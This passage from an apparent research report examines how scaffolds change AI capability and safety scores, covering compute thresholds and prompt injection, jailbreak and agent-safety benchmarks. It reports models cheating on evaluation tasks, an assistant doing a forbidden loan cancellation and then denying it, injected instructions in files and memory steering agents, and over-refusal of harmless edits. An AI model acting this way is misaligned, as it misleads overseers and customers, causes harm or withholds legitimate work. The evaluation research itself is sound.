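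Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. The omission makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk. It would be a serious flaw if someone used the same scores to argue that gpt-oss was the more capable model.

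### How METR and the UK institute test models now

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and picks the one that other copies of the model rate highest.

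In February 2026, METR (2026) checked whether the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds underestimated what models can do by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. It found no significant difference. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resampled results for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

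An earlier change of testing software did affect some models' results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that o3's estimated horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes on the same tasks, and GPT-4o's fell from 9 to 6 minutes. Both models had scored significantly higher on individual tasks under the old software.

For recent models, cheating has become a bigger problem than the choice of scaffold. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its private reasoning, as well as a version without guardrails and a guide to setting up Codex. The model often exploited faults in the tasks, for example to extract source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures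 a robust measurement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks are becoming harder to measure.

The UK's AISI now treats capability as a curve showing how performance changes with the number of tokens a model may use. In its *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. A test with the lower limit would have missed most of that ability. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until the limit reached at least 30 million tokens.

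More computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual computing budget. The institute thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work by running code or trying an attack. If so, a model that judges whether messages are hateful would probably stop improving early, because it can't check its verdicts. A system that searches for software flaws could keep improving with much more computation.

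AISI finds that the cost per success falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A buyer would choose a budget near the point where that cost is lowest, but someone looking for the worst case should go well past it.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Regulators need to choose which models to examine before anyone has tested them, and several laws base that choice on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest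 requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with 7 × 10²³ operations falls well below both compute thresholds, at roughly a fourteenth of the European one and a 140th of the American one. But it exceeds 10²³ operations, the figure that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use to identify general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties such as documentation.

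The main argument that scaffolding weakens these thresholds is that none of them counts the computation a scaffold uses after training. The UK institute's protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Multiplying 7 × 10²³ by 20 gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold, but multiplying it by 5 leaves it well below. This is only a rough illustration, because a gain of that size on some tasks doesn't make a model equivalent in general to one trained with 20 times the compute.

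For example, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 kept up with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws. A model of that size would need about 62 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so Qwen is probably below it and almost certainly below the American ones. A company that builds a scaffold around somebody else's open model hasn't trained anything, so the thresholds don't apply to it, even if its scaffold makes the model dangerous.

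One reason to keep training compute as a first filter is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an auditor can check it from records. Nobody can predict what scaffolds other people will build, and a threshold based on test scores would need rules for the scaffold, the budget and the treatment of cheating. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much could depend on those rules.

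Large models can use scaffolds too, and they often stay ahead. Across the seven scaffolds in *Harness-Bench*, Qwen's best average was 65.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol's worst was 66.5, so no choice among them would have put Qwen ahead. If the aim is to find the most capable systems first, starting with the models that took the most compute still makes sense.

A threshold also determines only which models get closer examination, and that examination can account for scaffolds. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the Act, developers should elicit capabilities with methods that match what attackers could do and with scaffolds like those users will have.

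Using compute as a filter seems reasonable on this evidence, but only if regulators can also examine models below the threshold. The EU's Act lets the Commission designate such a model as a systemic risk, and the criteria include the tools it can use. The American thresholds are more rigid, although California's law requires a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027. For a model as small as the one in the office, even the Commission would probably use its power only after someone had shown what the model could do in a good scaffold.

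## Do safety scores of a bare model hold once it is put in a scaffold?

A bare model's safety scores often hold on average once it is put in a scaffold, but they don't reliably predict how a particular model will do on a particular test. In a large controlled study, two common scaffolds kept the average safety score within 2 points of the bare model's, while a third lowered it by 7.3 points. Under the third, one model became far more sycophantic (likelier to tell users what they want to hear) and another became far less so. For most of the models, a good part of the loss seems to have occurred because the scaffold dropped the answer options, so that part may reflect the test more than the model.

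This matters to buyers because the safety scores that developers publish mostly come from bare models answering multiple-choice questions.

### Six models, four tests and three scaffolds

Gringras tested six models: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model got 2,617 test items four times, once directly with a single prompt and once in each of three scaffolds. Gringras excluded some results, mostly answers from the wrong version of Gemini, which left 60,112. Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data, but the final analysis departed from the plan in places, for example by adding Mistral.

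| Test | Items | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | Choosing the answer a passage supports, or "unknown" if it supports none, instead of following a stereotype |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer over popular misconceptions |
| Sycophancy items | 500 | Choosing an answer that goes against the user's stated views |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Refusing 125 harmful requests and answering 375 harmless ones |

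Code marked the first three tests, which are multiple-choice, and Gemini 3 Flash marked the replies to the fourth. All four are proxies for safety, and none measures whether a model would deceive its developers or help someone build a weapon.

In the ReAct loop, the model had up to five rounds and could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, but not web search. It used a tool in only about a quarter of runs. In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafted an answer, a second copy criticised it as possibly unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false, and the first copy could then revise it once.

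In the map-reduce scaffold, one model call splits the item into sub-questions, several "worker" calls answer one sub-question each, and a final call, the reducer, combines their answers into one. This is a form of decomposition, but the model writes new sub-questions for every item, so nobody has checked them.

### What the averages hide

The direct call gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time, ReAct 75.1%, multi-agent 75.0% and map-reduce 68.6%. The first two scaffolds therefore count as equivalent to the direct call under the registered margin of 2 points. Map-reduce produced one extra failure for every 14 items. The results for each test look much less reassuring (changes from the direct call, in points):

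| | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy items | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent average hardly moved because gains on two tests offset most of a large loss on BBQ. Only four of these twelve changes can be shown to be within 2 points of zero, and three of those four are for ReAct.

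The loss on BBQ looks like excessive caution. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage answered, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where the right answer was "unknown". In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how strongly the instructions warned about bias. The mildest version changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points. The strictest lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and "unknown" answers to answerable questions rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. However, a strict warning about misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA. The wording of a critic's instructions can therefore matter more than extra calls.

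The same scaffold can improve one safety result and worsen another. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of harmful requests, down from 94.4%.

Averages across models are just as misleading. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce changed the average rate of non-sycophantic answers by less than half a point. But Opus 4.6's rate fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

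The sub-questions may explain this. In these items, users describe themselves and often mention their politics. At least one sub-question repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of the items Opus split and about a quarter of those Llama split. Opus gave the non-sycophantic answer to 18.7% of the items where this happened and 46.0% of the rest. For Llama, the figures were 12.4% and 35.8%. Splitting may therefore reduce sycophancy when it keeps the user's opinions away from the workers. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the two groups of items may differ in other ways.

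The study also has a conflict of interest, because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, and details such as the prompt format could suit that model. Without Opus in the data, map-reduce still lowers the average by 5.6 points, but the much smaller drops for the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant.

### One item in map-reduce

Here is an invented item in the style of BBQ: "Margaret, who is 78, and Priya, who is 24, were at the library to print their train tickets. Who needed help with the printer?" The options are (A) Margaret, (B) Priya and (C) cannot be determined. The passage doesn't show who needed help, so the right answer is C.

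1. The first call sees the whole item and splits it. One sub-question is "What were the two women doing at the library?" and another is "Is a 78-year-old or a 24-year-old more likely to need help with a printer?"

2. The worker that gets the second sub-question sees neither the passage nor option C. It answers "the 78-year-old", which is a defensible reply to the question it received.

3. The reducer gets the original item, with its options, and the workers' answers. One of those answers points to Margaret, so the reducer chooses A.

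None of the steps is absurd, but together they make a stereotype look like evidence. Something like this may explain why DeepSeek's rate of stereotyped answers to unanswerable BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

To see where the options went, Gringras recorded what every call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the items had options when they entered the scaffold, but only 8 of the 423 prompts then sent to workers contained any.

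### Putting the options back

Gringras next added the options to every worker's prompt, instructed the workers to consider them, and ran five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe.

| | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
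| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Opus lost 32 safe answers under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 29 of them. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%), and the added instruction may also have helped. Restoring the options did not help Llama, so its loss must have had another cause.

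Two smaller tests also suggest that the damage comes from information the workers don't receive. When Gringras prompted five models to reason at length but left the item whole, their accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered their accuracy on the same items by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning isn't the problem. In the other test, a map-reduce program built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, also gave every worker the original question. DeepSeek lost 4 points with that program on 50 BBQ items, compared with 28 points with Gringras's own version.

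A scaffold designer can easily pass the full item to every call, but that doesn't guarantee a good result. In the hate-speech tests by Paschalides and colleagues, the split prompts included the definition and the rule, but splitting still lowered scores more often than it raised them.

### Why the question format moves scores

A multiple-choice question becomes open-ended when its answer options are lost. To measure the effect of format, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both forms, with the full question in every call. The table leaves out ten factual questions about AI, where the format made no clear difference.

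| | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy items | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Both columns cover the same models and question content, so changes in training can't explain the differences of roughly 5 to 20 points. Multiple choice requires a model to recognise an answer, while an open question requires it to produce one. Recognition is probably easier on MMLU because the correct answer is listed. On a sycophancy item, the answer that would please the user is also listed, which may make the model more likely to choose it, although Gringras did not test this explanation.

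Answer format can also change which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models on multiple-choice questions (57.1% against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus was the least sycophantic when answers were open-ended (75.0% against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A buyer who saw only one of these results could easily choose the wrong model for the intended use.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes answer multiple-choice questions correctly by picking the least incorrect option. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, notes that forced choices systematically change models' answers but that researchers disagree about the direction of the change.

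The effect on refusals is more extreme. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters on questions about hazardous knowledge. The models almost never refused when they had to pick a lettered answer, even on questions that they usually refused in open form. Inside the model, the choice of letter forms quickly, and the gradual build-up towards refusal seen with open questions never starts. A multiple-choice score on such questions therefore measures what the model knows, and a developer has to use open questions to find out whether it would refuse.

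Part of the gap in Gringras's data may come from the marking, because code marked the multiple-choice answers and Gemini 3 Flash marked the open ones. A check of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient marks, but a language model did that check too. While Gringras was trying out ready-made scaffolds, the marking software also counted the "I" in replies such as "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. This error inflated the gap between two scaffolds to 48 points, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15. When Opus ran in map-reduce, 5.7% of its multiple-choice answers were unreadable. Its score on those tests falls by 14.7 points if the unreadable answers count as unsafe, but by 10.7 if they are left out.

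Neither the multiple-choice nor the open-ended format gives the true score. Gringras recommends reporting both, and the more useful one is whichever is closer to the model's actual job. An open-ended test suits a chatbot, while a multiple-choice test suits a judge that returns "breach" or "no breach", provided every model call that needs the answer options receives them.

### How a small share of variance can mislead

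Gringras also attributed 15.1% of the variation in the 60,112 results to the choice of test and 0.5% to the choice of scaffold. The small share for scaffolds doesn't necessarily mean that they hardly matter.

When one of four set-ups lowers the safety rate by 7 points, the choice of set-up still accounts for only about half a percent of the variance in results. Each result is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), so if a share p of them is safe, their variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.194 when p is about 0.737. The average safety rates for the four set-ups (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of only 0.0009. That is 0.4% of the total, close to the 0.5% from Gringras's fuller calculation. Most of the variation, 77.6%, is between individual answers within the same combination of model, test and scaffold. The choice of test accounts for a large share mainly because some tests are much harder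 than others. In the direct call, models gave the safe answer to 90.8% of BBQ items but only 33.8% of sycophancy items.

The 0.5% also covers only the scaffold's average effect. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce changed Opus's and Llama's scores by −16.8 and +18.8 points, which average to a gain of only 1 point. Effects that depend on the test or the model are counted separately, and the interaction between scaffold and test accounts for 1.5%. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffold.

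A single overall safety score is of little use. Gringras estimated how reliably such a score would rank the models if someone chose other tests and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25 (interval 0 to 0.88), so the ranking could be nearly useless or quite good. A buyer would learn more from a model's results on the one or two tests closest to the planned use.

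### Can a questionnaire predict what an agent does?

Many safety tests describe a hypothetical situation to a bare model in a few lines and ask what it would do. Treating the answers as evidence about an agent, a model whose scaffold lets it act, assumes that a model's answers to short descriptions predict its behaviour in the real situation, inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call this assumption scaffold-generalisation in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* and give four reasons to doubt it.

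A bare model and a scaffolded one receive different inputs. A model answering a questionnaire might be told that its company will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A scaffolded agent might come across the same news in one line of a colleague's email, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files, without being told that it had a choice to make. Models often change their answers after trivial changes in wording, so a difference this large could easily change what they do.

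Outputs also differ, because a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made actions, while an agent builds its own out of small steps, such as opening a file or sending a message, that may each look harmless.

An agent also interacts with its surroundings over many rounds, reacting to the results of its earlier steps, and its early mistakes make later ones more likely. Some harms become visible only at the end, so a single reply can't reveal them.

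A scaffold changes the model's internal processing by prompting it to plan, storing memories and making it reason before it acts. On one arithmetic puzzle, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate from about 7% to 74%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Gringras's data are relevant to all four points, though more to some than to others.

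The data support the point about inputs best. Removing the options or warning more strongly about bias moved some scores by 20 points or more. The data also give some support to the point about outputs, because switching from a letter to a free reply moved safety scores by 5 to 20 points, and the step from replies to actions is much bigger. The point about internal processing has less support, since extra reasoning changed little when the item stayed whole. The data barely test interaction, because no ReAct run lasted more than five rounds, most used no tool, and nothing outside the model changed in response to what it did.

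These results are enough to reject the default assumption that a bare model's safety scores hold in a scaffold, because for some models they don't, even in simple scaffolds that can't act. But the results don't justify rejecting every questionnaire. ReAct changed three of the four scores by no more than 2 points on average, which suggests that a score can hold when the scaffold passes the question on unchanged.

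Gringras compared models' answers to the same questionnaire with and without a scaffold. The main worry is what a model does when it has tools and a real opportunity to cause harm. Even perfect agreement between the two sets of answers would not show this. Only tests in which agents execute actions can.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also propose checking whether a safety test works by training some models to have a known bad tendency, putting them in various scaffolds and seeing whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, a good score on that test means little. This is hard to do for a tendency as broad as "unsafe", but much easier for a judge, because a team can write messages that clearly break the policy and count how many the judge flags.

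### Retesting a judge after a change of scaffold

The four differences are smaller for a judge than for an agent. The judge in the office reads one short message, chooses from fixed answers and changes nothing in the world, so a questionnaire is a reasonable approximation of its work. The risk is that the scaffold withholds something the judge needs, as map-reduce did. If the model is asked "does the recipient work elsewhere?" without being shown the recipient's address, and "cannot tell" is not a permitted answer, it has to guess. The fixed rule for clause 7 then treats the guess as a fact.

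A team can catch this by logging and reading the exact prompt each call receives for a few dozen messages. It should also rerun its labelled cases whenever someone changes the backbone model, how the scaffold splits the work, or the wording of a critic's instructions, because changing each of these affected the results in Gringras's experiments.

A small judge needs this retesting at least as much as a large one. Gringras tested no open model below 70 billion parameters, so these results don't show how a 4-billion-parameter model would react to the same scaffolds. Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on the same items, so results from larger models are not a reliable guide.

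## Do refusals and rule-following hold when a scaffold gives the model tools?

Refusals and rule-following hold for some combinations of model and scaffold and fail badly for others, and tests of the model without a scaffold don't reliably predict which. With ordinary users, changing the scaffold usually moves a model's rate of correct behaviour by a few percentage points, but when someone is trying to cause harm, the same model can be several times less safe in one scaffold than in another.

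A model with tools can refund a fee, delete a file or send a message, so researchers can check what it did as well as what it wrote.

### Banking rules in five scaffolds

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tests rule-following most directly, using a simulated retail bank in which the model acts as the bank's assistant. The model has 13 tools for making changes, such as blocking a card, and 6 for looking things up. A forty-section manual gives the rules, many adapted from EU law. For example, a customer may withdraw from a loan within 14 days, and the assistant must never reveal that a money-laundering check flagged a transfer. The simulation carries out every action the model chooses, even a forbidden one, so the log shows which rules the model broke.

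Four open-weight models of moderate size each worked in five scaffolds:

- Pipeline: software does every lookup first, and the model returns a list of actions and a message.
- Tool loop: the model calls one tool at a time and sees each result, with the whole manual in its prompt.
- Policy by search: the tool loop, but the model can see the manual only through a keyword search that returns two sections.
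- Long memory: the tool loop plus 80 harmless entries about the customer's history.
- Reviewer: the tool loop plus a second copy of the same model, which approves or blocks each action and message before it takes effect.

There were 39 situations, each with two wordings and with or without an impatient customer and a reminder of satisfaction targets. That makes 156 cases, and 3,120 episodes across the models and scaffolds. In each episode the customer sends a second, scripted message, which asks for an exception if the right outcome was a refusal. Code scored the actions and messages. An episode was correct if the model did nothing forbidden and everything required (percentages):

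| | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| All four | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

The averages differ by only 4.8 points, but Qwen's best and worst scaffolds differ by 11.5 points, or 18 of its 156 cases. Qwen was the most compliant of the four models when it had the reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the difference was three cases, which could easily be due to chance.

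Whether scaffolds affect these models differently is less certain. If every model responded to the scaffolds in the same way, differences at least this large would still arise about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The test also had little variation to measure, because the models were nearly perfect on 7 of the 11 groups of rules in every scaffold except policy by search.

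In an easier pilot, with a shorter manual and customers who gave the number of days instead of dates, every scaffold scored between 97.3% and 100%. A company that tested only easy cases would have concluded that the scaffold made no difference.

Some expected problems were small or absent. Models in the pipeline, the tool loop and the long-memory scaffold never broke a rule about the order of steps, such as checking identity before disclosing a balance. The impatient customer had no clear effect. The long memory raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%. When models got the policy through search, they broke a rule in 17.1% of episodes where the search missed the relevant section and in 10.3% where it found it.

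### Wrong dates and false denials

No scaffold fixed the models' errors on rules that required counting days. Models handled 67% to 71% of the loan-withdrawal cases correctly, depending on the scaffold, and their most common error was cancelling a loan they should have left in place. They also struggled with the 13-month limit on claims for unauthorised payments. Huyut had switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made this worse. A line of code could do the subtraction instead, as it does for clause 7 in the office.

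In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the assistant carried out a forbidden action and sent the customer a message denying it. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then told the customer it could not do so. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded these episodes as correct refusals.

This happened most often in the pipeline, in 41% of violations. There the model writes its actions and its message in a single reply, and in several cases it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, after it had listed the cancellation. The 26% is approximate because two language models identified the denials and the scripted second message may have prompted some of them. But both models' labels agreed well with Huyut's blind reading of 100 episodes.

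### Can a model review itself?

The reviewer was the most effective change in the bank. With it, violations fell from 9.6% of episodes (60) to 6.4% (40). Over-refusals did not rise (1.6% without the reviewer, 1.4% with it), although Huyut had predicted that they would. Adding the reviewer took about 1.8 times as many input tokens.

The reviewer didn't help with the 14-day window, probably because it made the same mistake about dates as the model it was checking. The reviewer did raise the share of correct episodes on unauthorised payments from 69% to 88%.

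Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, got a much worse result from self-review on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them. When it reviewed its own answers, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones, while gpt-oss-20b, from another model family, rejected one. After one round of revision, the score rose to 58 with self-review, which is not a significant improvement, and to 64 with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer.

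Self-review did little damage only because the solver usually kept its answer when the reviewer wrongly rejected it, as it did in 15 of 18 cases. In the other three, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A weaker reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted almost everything and changed no final answers. The comparison makes gpt-oss-20b look somewhat better than it should, because 16 of its reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances.

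The tasks may explain the difference. The bank's reviewer compared a proposed action with a written rule, whereas the mathematics reviewer had to find an error in a long solution. The bank reviewer's blocks were also binding, so a reviewer that wrongly rejected a third of proper actions could have stopped a lot of legitimate business. A team should therefore measure how often a reviewer rejects permitted actions before giving it the power to block. Neither experiment shows that a model with 4 billion parameters could do the reviewer's job.

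### Harmful chemistry requests

Refusals can weaken in a scaffold even when the request stays the same. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson gave four GPT models 50 requests for harmful chemistry, both without a scaffold and in five scaffolds built for scientific work. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of three replies gave harmful help, as judged by GPT-5.5.

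| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

Harmful compliance rose in ten of the 20 pairs, stayed the same in six and fell in four. Each request accounts for 2 points, so many of these changes are negligible, but six of the rises were of 10 points or more. In the worst case, GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent gave harmful help in 50% of individual replies, compared with 1.3% without a scaffold, so the rise doesn't depend on counting the best of three attempts.

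GPT-6 Luna looks safe in every scaffold, but in DrugAgent its explicit refusals fell from 46% to 9% while harmful compliance hardly changed. Most of its replies there were therefore neither recognisable refusals nor useful to someone trying to cause harm. Some may have been failed attempts to help, in which case a more capable model could succeed.

Lee and colleagues also used an automated attack that keeps rewording a request in response to the model's earlier replies. Against GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 2% of requests without a scaffold and on 38% to 60% in the five scaffolds. Against GPT-5.2, it already succeeded on 56% of requests without a scaffold, and the rate with one ranged from 36% in CACTUS to 76% in two others. The researchers ran the attack only once per request in each set-up, so they couldn't measure how much these figures vary by chance.

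Tools may not be the cause. Disabling Biomni's tools raised the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 from 56% to 60% and lowered it against GPT-6 Luna from 28% to 22%. Disabling STELLA's external tools or its memory changed the rates by no more than 4 points. Instructions, extra context or repeated model calls could each be responsible. The scaffolds also did not simply trade safety for ability. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of science questions from 62% to 76% without making it more compliant, while DrugAgent lowered the score to 28%.

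### Instructions hidden in files and memory

For *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user asks for something harmless, but a web page, message or set-up guide that the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. They kept the task, the user's three messages and the starting files the same across three general-purpose scaffolds, and ran every case three times. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of runs in which the attacker achieved their goal.

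| | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. GLM completed the user's task in 95% of runs in OpenClaw and 93% in Nanobot, so its greater safety in Nanobot did not come from doing less. GPT-5.4 marked the runs, and its marks matched code-based checks on about 90% of a sample. Differences of a few points are therefore unreliable, but marking errors do not explain GLM's 42-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot.

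Recognising an attack often didn't stop it. In OpenClaw, GLM explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. GLM therefore both identified a risk and carried out the attacker's instruction in at least 46.9% of runs (92.2 + 54.7 − 100). A correct judgment needs enforcement, such as software that blocks the action.

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which the attacker's text first enters the agent's memory, a saved skill or a shared file, then takes effect later, when the user makes an ordinary request. It scores 328 such cases from 0 to 100, with higher scores when the agent stops the attack earlier.

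GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code, where attacks succeeded in 16.9% of cases, and 62.3 in Codex, where they succeeded in 4.0%. Within Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 for MiniMax M2.5 to 58.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model and the scaffold both mattered, but one model in two scaffolds is weak evidence for comparing their importance. Kimi K3 scored almost the same in two other scaffolds (43.3 and 44.5), although neither scaffold could run all the cases.

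Each case ran once, with the most permissive settings that each scaffold offered. A user who leaves permission checks on may get better results.

### Risky coding tasks with harmless twins

An agent can also avoid harm by failing at the task. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless one that requires similar work. A risky task counted towards a model's score only if the model completed the harmless one in all four attempts. The benchmark used the same tasks across 11 models and five scaffolds, with the same code-based checks for actual harm, such as a secret reaching an outside server.

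GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, and on 77.0% in Codex. It completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both. But for the other ten models, harm rates in the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 to 15 percentage points, much less than the gap between the safest and least safe models in any one scaffold.

A task counted as unsafe if any of four runs caused harm, which makes the figures look high. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code was unsafe on 20.9% of tasks. If every task carried the same risk, about 5.7% of single runs would cause harm, since 1 − (1 − 0.057)⁴ is about 0.209.

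The one model below 10 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B, caused harm on 89% to 98% of the tasks that counted, whichever scaffold it had. While writing the tasks, Feng and colleagues tried them on this same model in Mini-SWE-agent and revised many of those on which it behaved safely. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much worse a 4-billion-parameter model is than a large one. They also come from a model acting as an agent, which is much harder than judging one message.

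A scaffold's instructions may explain some of the harm. Codex's prompt includes an instruction to keep going until the request is fully resolved. In one run, Kimi K3 recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but decided that its instructions to work autonomously didn't allow it to, and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, it decided that they did not override its judgment about safety, and stopped. Feng and colleagues did not repeat the test without the instruction, so their results don't show how often it changes the outcome.

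### When the scaffold made little difference

*SABER* (Huyut, Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents committed harmful violations at nearly the same rate in three scaffolds. Many of its 716 tasks have no attacker, and the danger comes from the agent's own choice of command. Even the best of 13 models caused harm in more than 54% of runs, so a better scaffold could have lowered the rate substantially. The paper also cites a contrary result from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), in which the same model's safety differed between its developer's own scaffold and a shared one.

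In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) asked an agent for harmless office edits and later for an unsafe one, such as removing an approval step. GLM 5.1 made 21% to 23% of the requested unsafe edits in each of the three scaffolds they tried, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made 91% to 93%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, moving to Claude Code changed the rate from 20.5% to 24.4%.

In Codex, GPT-5.3's rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the model also nearly stopped making the harmless edits that users had asked for. A score that rewards useful edits as well as safe ones fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. If the study had not included harmless requests, the drop in the rate would have looked like its best safety result.

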